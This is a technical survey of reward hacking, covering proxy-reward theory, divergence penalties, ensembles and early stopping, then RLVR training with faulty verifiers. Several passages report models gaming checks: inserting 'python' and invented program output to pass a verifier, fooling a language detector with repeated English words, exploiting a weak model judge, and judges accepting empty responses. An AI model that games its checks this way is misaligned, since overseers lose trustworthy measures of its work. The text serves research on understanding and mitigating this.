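Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. A proxy can count as hackable because of policies that training might never reach, no matter how little true reward the agent would lose.

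### Good on average, bad at the top

A proxy can be accurate on almost all of a model's responses and still select a bad one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example with three responses:

| Response | Probability before training | True reward | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| bad, but with a feature the proxy overrates | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

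The correlation between the two rewards is 0.88 before training. With a KL penalty of β, the best policy for the proxy has these averages:

| β | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before training | 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| no penalty | 3.91 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A moderate penalty moves probability from the fair response to the good one. With a weaker penalty, the bad response becomes the most likely, which raises the proxy reward by 0.02.

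If the bad response were a hundred times rarer, the correlation would be almost 1, but a policy trained without a penalty would still end up giving that response. A low average error on ordinary responses therefore means that the policy has to move further from the reference before the loss appears, but it doesn't limit the loss after unlimited optimisation.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this into a guarantee. They start from a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r > 0 under a base policy, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimising it gives less true reward than the base policy earns. Measure each reward's improvement over the base policy in standard deviations under that policy. Then

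true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of (new occupancy / base occupancy) under the new policy, minus 1. The bound holds because the standardised proxy is the sum of r times the standardised true reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². A policy with divergence χ² can raise the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so any further improvement in the proxy must come from the true reward.

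In the three-response example with β = 0.04, the bound guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.086, and the actual improvement is 0.118. Without a penalty, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.37, and the actual loss is 0.34.

### Stronger divergence penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward during training. This differs from the usual penalty in two ways.

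The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than the KL divergence to increases in the probability of responses that were rare before training. The policy that raised the chance of a one-in-a-billion error to 1% had a KL divergence of 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. A limit on chi-squared divergence blocks the construction of Kwa and colleagues if the error has finite variance, but it can also fail if the variance is infinite.

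The penalty also applies to occupancies, whereas the usual penalty compares action probabilities in each state. Small changes in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee anything about the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

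They compared the penalties in five simulated tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. For the chatbot, a larger reward model supplied the true reward.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
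| pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty helped most in the glucose and tomato tasks. Its advantage for the chatbot was small compared with the spread between KL runs. All the penalised results use the strength that gave the highest true reward, so they show what each penalty can achieve if a designer chooses its strength well. The theory sets the strength from r, but estimating r requires some measurements of true reward. It also offers no protection in situations the base policy never visits, and a weak proxy may not allow any guaranteed improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition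 of a correlated proxy.

### Stopping early

A KL penalty may do little more than stop training sooner. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Stopping at the peak requires some knowledge of the true reward. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL limit of about log(pM), but p is a simplification that nobody can measure from a real data set. Karwowski and colleagues instead assume the designer knows that the directions of the true and proxy rewards differ by at most an angle θ. Any step at an angle of less than 90° − θ to the proxy direction must then raise the true reward. They use this fact to derive a stopping method that provably prevents the true reward from falling.

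This method can be too cautious. The robot that polishes taps would stop at a true reward of 0.58, because its next step is at 87° to the proxy. It would avoid the drop to 0.20 but never learn to spend the whole day in the kitchen, which would earn a reward of 1. Quantilisation also limits optimisation, by choosing at random among options that score well enough.

### Several reward models, and cautious scores

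Designers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. If four models have independent normal errors, each with the same variance as the true reward, an average score of 3 implies a true reward of 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the same score from a single model. Taking the lowest score protects against rare huge errors. If three models each overrate one response in a thousand, independently of each other, all three overrate the same response only once in a billion.

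This works only if the models make different mistakes. Models trained on the same comparisons may all learn that annotators like long answers, and then none will flag an answer that is too long. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles help, including a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

*Pessimism* lowers a response's score according to how uncertain the reward model is about it. UCB does the opposite, adding a bonus to uncertain actions so that the agent tries them and learns from the result. A policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons gets no new feedback to correct an overrated response. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the most likely reward function can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds. The proof requires the comparisons to cover the kinds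 of response that a good policy would give. The designer also needs a sound measure of uncertainty, because a reward model can be wrong about a response even when its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Collecting new labels during training

Another remedy is to pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's current responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a run of length d into k such rounds adds

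b × d × log k

to the final gold reward. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They had not tested either assumption, and expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

New labels can correct a reward model that has misjudged unfamiliar responses, but they don't correct the evaluators' own mistakes. In the experiments with gold rewards, the labels were right by definition, so the measured curves leave out any loss from labels that differ from what people want.

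## 2025 and 2026: language models trained with verifiers that make mistakes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its rewards from a verifier instead of a learned reward model. A verifier that compares text can reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and one that runs a short list of tests can accept a faulty program. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, note that researchers still often treat the verifier's verdicts as exact.

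RLVR systems commonly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which standardises the marks within each group of responses to the same question. A response's standardised mark is its *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of eight responses, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted response has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

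### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a verifier's errors only slow training down or can also change where it ends. They follow p, the share of wrong answers the model gives to one question, and write it as p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is an adjustable parameter. The verifier errs at random, with a false-positive rate f₊ and a false-negative rate f₋. With J = 1 − f₊ − f₋, the average mark is

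q = (1 − f₋) − Jp,

and the standard deviation of the marks is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

Right answers get an average mark of 1 − f₋, which is Jp above q, so in a large group their average advantage is Jp/σ. For wrong answers it is −J(1 − p)/σ. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to z is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. The average push on z is therefore

p × (1 − p) × (−J(1 − p)/σ) + (1 − p) × (−p) × (Jp/σ) = −(J/σ) p(1 − p).

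A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With learning rate η, this gives

dp/dt = −η (J/σ(p)) p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, wrong answers die out.
- If J is 0, p has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If J is below 0, wrong answers take over.

The factor p²(1 − p)² makes learning slow on questions the model almost always gets right or wrong. If the model never gets a question right, there are no correct answers to reinforce, regardless of the verifier.

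Suppose the model is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones. Then J is 0.6, q is 0.4, σ is 0.49 and J/σ is 1.22. With a verifier that makes no mistakes, σ is 0.5 and J/σ is 2, so the verifier's mistakes slow learning to 61% of that speed.

Rad and colleagues sum up their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that as long as J is positive, errors affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. They also treat the slowdown as uniform, so that halving J roughly doubles the training needed. In their own equation, however, the slowdown grows as wrong answers become rarer, because σ also depends on the errors. In this example, it takes twice as long as with exact marks to bring wrong answers down from 50% to 10%, and 4.3 times as long to bring them down to 1%. With exact marks, σ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which increases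 the remaining advantages. False negatives keep σ large, so p eventually falls as 1/t instead of 1/t².

### The code experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit tests as correct and flipped their verdicts at random. The accuracies below are averages over five runs, measured on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps. The last column applies the equation to a question that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, which was about its average error rate before training.

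| J | f₊ | f₋ | Accuracy | Change | Predicted speed at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 23% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% | −12.6 | −7% |

The sign of J predicted the direction correctly. The two rows with J = 0.3 show that J alone does not determine the speed, since false positives slowed learning more than false negatives did. Rad and colleagues connect this with the 1/t and 1/t² laws, but under those laws false positives would do less harm. σ explains the difference better, because when most answers are wrong, a high false-positive rate produces many more incorrect marks than an equally high false-negative rate. Under the equation, false negatives become more harmful once the model is mostly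 right.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than predicted. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, it may have written more responses that exceeded the length limit. Such responses score zero even if their reasoning is sound, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

None of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one when training stopped. The experiment therefore supports the claim about how noise affects the speed of learning, but it was too short to test the claim about the eventual result, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge.

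### How much random error other models tolerate

Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped all the rewards for a random share of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped, J is zero and the model did not learn. Both results fit the equation. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J is 0.4 and the equation predicts only a delay.

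Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. They too inverted whole groups of rewards, drawing new errors each time a question came up. With exact rewards, the model passed an average of 89.0% of tests late in training. The average was less than 1 percentage point lower at flip rates up to 20%, 2 points lower at 30%, and much lower at 40%.

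The evidence for a threshold is weak, because the validation set had only 90 problems. At 20% flips, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The model also learned partly from a fixed penalty for responses without a properly marked code block. Plesner and colleagues never flipped this penalty, so the model could learn to format its answers even when the test results were useless. They cannot separate the gain from formatting from better programming.

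*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced errors into the answer key by replacing some correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70% of the answers in the key were wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did clearly worse when 50% or more were wrong.

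Rahman and colleagues connect this difference to how quickly a model memorises its training questions. When they trained on only eight mathematics questions with correct keys, Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. Llama improved less on new questions, and another language model judged that its reasoning supported its correct final answers less often. With noisy keys, Llama's training reward was almost the same however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising the keys.

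The Llama models in this comparison had been through instruction training and the Qwen models had not, so the comparison alone does not identify the cause. In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, then on about 43,500 worked solutions. This model improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong. A version trained on the worked solutions without the extra mathematical text made no meaningful gain at that noise level. A model's tolerance for errors therefore depends partly on what it learned before reinforcement learning.

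### Why wrong keys do less harm than J predicts

A wrong answer key that matches a common mistake gives the question a negative J. If the model learned each question separately, it would get worse on every such question, and training with 70% of the keys wrong would be disastrous.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* offers an explanation. The same parameters produce all of a model's answers, so what it learns from questions with correct keys also helps on the others. When half the keys were wrong, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's most common answers at first rose equally on both kinds of question, but later fell behind on those with wrong keys.

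The paper also distinguishes wrong answer keys that the model sometimes produces from those it never produces. If no response matches the key, every response gets a mark of 0, so all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to training. This reinforces no mistake, but it wastes data and can still lower accuracy. With 800 training questions, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% when 10% of the keys were of this kind, 38.7% at 30% and 36.1% at 50%.

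To remedy this, the researchers replace a key with the model's own most common answer if that answer has become steadily more frequent and has stayed the same over several rounds. This raised the score at 50% from 36.1% to 44.9%. The method would reinforce a mistake that the model makes more and more consistently.

### How a delay becomes a lasting loss

The equation puts no limit on training time, but real runs have a fixed budget, so a delay lowers the final score. In the earlier example, by the time training with exact marks has reduced wrong answers from 50% to 10%, training with the noisy verifier has reduced them only to 20%.

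Many runs also lower the learning rate during training, which makes it harder for a model slowed by verifier errors to catch up. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, OLMo3-7B reached 80.0% after 500 steps with a verifier that randomly rejected half of all right answers, compared with 93.5% with a verifier that made no errors. They say random errors generally delay learning, but this run ended before the model had caught up, with the learning rate close to zero.

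A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because its pull towards the reference model grows with distance. If the penalty has weight β, the two pulls on z cancel when

log-odds of a wrong answer in the reference − log-odds now = J / (β σ(p)).

If the reference model is right 20% of the time and β is 1, a model trained from it stops improving at 68% accuracy with a verifier that makes no mistakes, and at 46% with the verifier with a J of 0.6. More training does not close this gap, though a smaller β reduces it. Rad and colleagues use a somewhat different form of the penalty and also find that the accuracy at which the model stops improving depends on J.

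Both effects may explain why other studies found much larger losses from random flips. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri and colleagues' uncorrected runs lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, and they left out *clipping*, a standard limit on how far one update can change a response's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

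The effect of errors also depends on how they are grouped. If the verifier inverts every mark in a group, each advantage keeps its size but changes sign. If each group has a 10% chance of being inverted, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its correct value, and the ranking within each group is either correct or completely reversed.

Independent errors do more damage than whole-group errors on hard questions. If one of eight responses is right, its advantage is 2.65 with exact marks and averages 2.12 when all eight marks flip together 10% of the time. If each mark flips independently with the same probability, the average is 1.86, because one or more wrong responses often share the high mark. If all eight responses are wrong, a whole-group flip leaves the marks equal and has no effect, but independent flips reward at least one wrong response 57% of the time.

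Plesner and colleagues compared four ways of distributing a 10% error rate. The table gives the best share of tests passed during training.

| Unit of each error | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no errors | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| all results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| one test, for every response in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| all tests of one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

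Errors shared by the whole group lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while other errors lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of these figures come from only one or two runs, but shared errors did less harm in both models.

### Errors that depend on the response

All the calculations with J assume that the verifier treats every wrong answer alike. Egashira and colleagues dropped this assumption. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer exactly. They gave the verifier specific faults and measured true accuracy throughout. The table shows the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly after training.

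| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| none | 85.6 | 93.5 | |
| accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 | delay |
| accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | delay |
| rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 | delay |
| rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | delay |
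| rejects answers with a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | delay |
| rejects answers without that marker | 85.1 | 84.6 | delay |
| accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2 | 54.3 | plateau |
| accepts answers less than 100% off | 66.9 | 50.8 | plateau |
| accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | plateau |
| accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | collapse |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though after a longer delay. Models can adapt this way only if the verifier accepts some form of answer, so they have nothing to learn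 from in a subject where it rejects every answer.

Systematic false positives stop the learning instead. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, almost every answer fell within the tolerance after about 50 steps. All the responses to a question then received the same reward, so their advantages were zero. Training no longer pushed the model to get the last digits right, but it didn't undo what the model had already learned.

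The "python" fault was worse because the models wrote the word along with something that looked like a program and an invented output, instead of a normal solution. These responses always passed, so training made them more common until they replaced real calculation. With the "Certainly" fault, the models opened with that word and then mostly calculated as before.

The "python" verifier never rejected a right answer, so J equaled 1 − f₊ and could never fall below zero, but accuracy still collapsed. A positive J therefore guarantees learning only if the verifier's errors are random.

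Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model, and found the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

To find out which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They calculate every response's advantage from exact marks, then average over the responses that contain the trigger:

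C(t) = average true advantage of the responses containing trigger t.

Suppose one of four responses is right. Its true advantage is 1.73, and each wrong response has −0.58. A phrase that occurs in the right response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while one that occurs only in wrong responses has −0.58. Conditional advantage thus shows whether the behaviour that goes with a phrase tends to accompany right or wrong answers.

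The researchers then chose three-token phrases that OLMo3-7B already used in 5% to 15% of its responses. For each of about 60 phrases, they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted any response containing that phrase. The four runs below are examples.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy | Learned behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% | uses the phrase in additions and calculates correctly |
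| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% | the same |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% | calculates correctly without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% | repeats the instructions and gives no answer |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct solutions and led to a plateau, because once every response contained the phrase, correct and incorrect responses received the same marks. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start and usually disappeared if they were rare.

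The model of Rad and colleagues suggests why the starting frequency matters. When several kinds of response earn the same reward, an update raises the probability of the more common kind by more, because the language model samples it more often. The most common kind tends to displace the others. A response containing the trigger earns the same full reward as a correct calculation, so whichever is more common at the start has the advantage.

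The effect of a trigger also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models stopped using it, because a right answer always passed and so earned more reward on average. Some triggers are also hard to hit, and a verifier that accepted any response within a certain range of lengths mostly just delayed training.

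### Why the starting error rate predicts little

In these experiments, a verifier's error rates on the untrained model's responses, which a designer would normally measure, were a poor predictor of how well training would go. The verifier that rejected English had a false-negative rate close to 1 at the start, yet the models trained with it learned well. Models trained with the "python" verifier collapsed, even though its false-positive rate was very low at the start.

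Egashira and colleagues also compared two verifiers. One accepted approximate answers on both sides of the correct value, and the other on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start because its range was half as wide. But it produced worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it trained the model to answer consistently too high or too low.

The same fault can affect two models differently. An instruction-trained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. When the word was "Certainly" instead, the model stopped at a much lower level than the base models did.

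When the researchers used a perfect verifier in one step out of ten, most of the runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct calculation, so their answers passed both verifiers.

### Error rates of real verifiers

Engineers rarely know which of these patterns their verifier resembles, but audits give some idea of how often verifiers fail and whether they accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi collected the following figures.

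When rule-based checkers for mathematics make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. On MATH-500, one rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, usually with a different notation, format or language. Acceptance rates depend heavily on settings. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics, and accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions.

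Language models used as verifiers err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. On MATH-500, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.50. One exception is El Mansouri and colleagues' mathematics grader, which erred mostly by rejecting right answers. Model judges can also be led to accept responses with no content, including empty ones. Some policies have learned to produce such responses during training, and their true accuracy then collapsed.

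Software tests check only the cases that someone thought of. An automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Of the tests written by a language model, 61.9% had the opposite defect and rejected the correct repair.

The harm from such errors again depends on whether the policy can exploit them. In one study of MBPP, incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly affected accuracy on properly tested programs. The number of false positives did not grow over 800 steps, so the model had not learned to exploit them. Ordinary false negatives caused a small but lasting loss in performance. A model trained with a rule-based mathematics checker finished at 51.8%, compared with 54.5% when a second verifier corrected the wrong rejections.

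Almost all of these rates were measured on fixed collections of responses, but responses change during training. One verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models, but only 17% of those from strong models. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of questions, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These measurements were made outside reinforcement learning, so they only suggest how a verifier's accuracy might change during training.

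Plesner and colleagues tracked training with two model judges, which predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the judge's marks kept rising. Qwen3 8B appears to have exploited the judge's errors, as happens with learned reward models. But Plesner and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause, because there was only one run per judge, and the judge's marks and the true scores came from different problems.

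### Gains from random rewards

Random marks have a J of zero, so by the equation, training on them should not improve a model. Shao and colleagues reported an exception in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. The Qwen gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

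Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far each update can push the probability of a choice. Suppose the limit is 20% of the current probability in either direction. A choice with a probability of 90% can never rise by 20%, so the limit never cuts off its rewards, but it can cut off its penalties. A choice with a probability of 1% can reach the limit in both directions. Even random rewards could therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of a computer program, which helps it solve mathematics problems.

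Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that could not have been in Qwen's training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Training with random rewards might therefore have made memorised answers easier to retrieve.

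A third group calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gain from random rewards. They also found such gains in models outside the Qwen family, and think that whether a model gains depends on its strength. Rad and colleagues likewise found that clipping does not change their equation as long as the updates are small. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

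Training without any useful feedback could still raise a model's accuracy substantially by making it favor its most likely answers more strongly. In the arithmetic task of Egashira and colleagues, untrained Qwen3-1.7B answered 20.6% of questions correctly at the normal sampling temperature and 53.3% at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature controls how much chance goes into each choice of word, so lowering it has a similar effect to such training.

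If a model improves even though 40% of the verifier's marks are wrong, part of the gain may have nothing to do with the marks. Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies in their survey that train a model, 44 of which use one from the Qwen family. They recommend that researchers include a run with random rewards for comparison, train models from more than one family, and test on questions published after the model's training data was collected.
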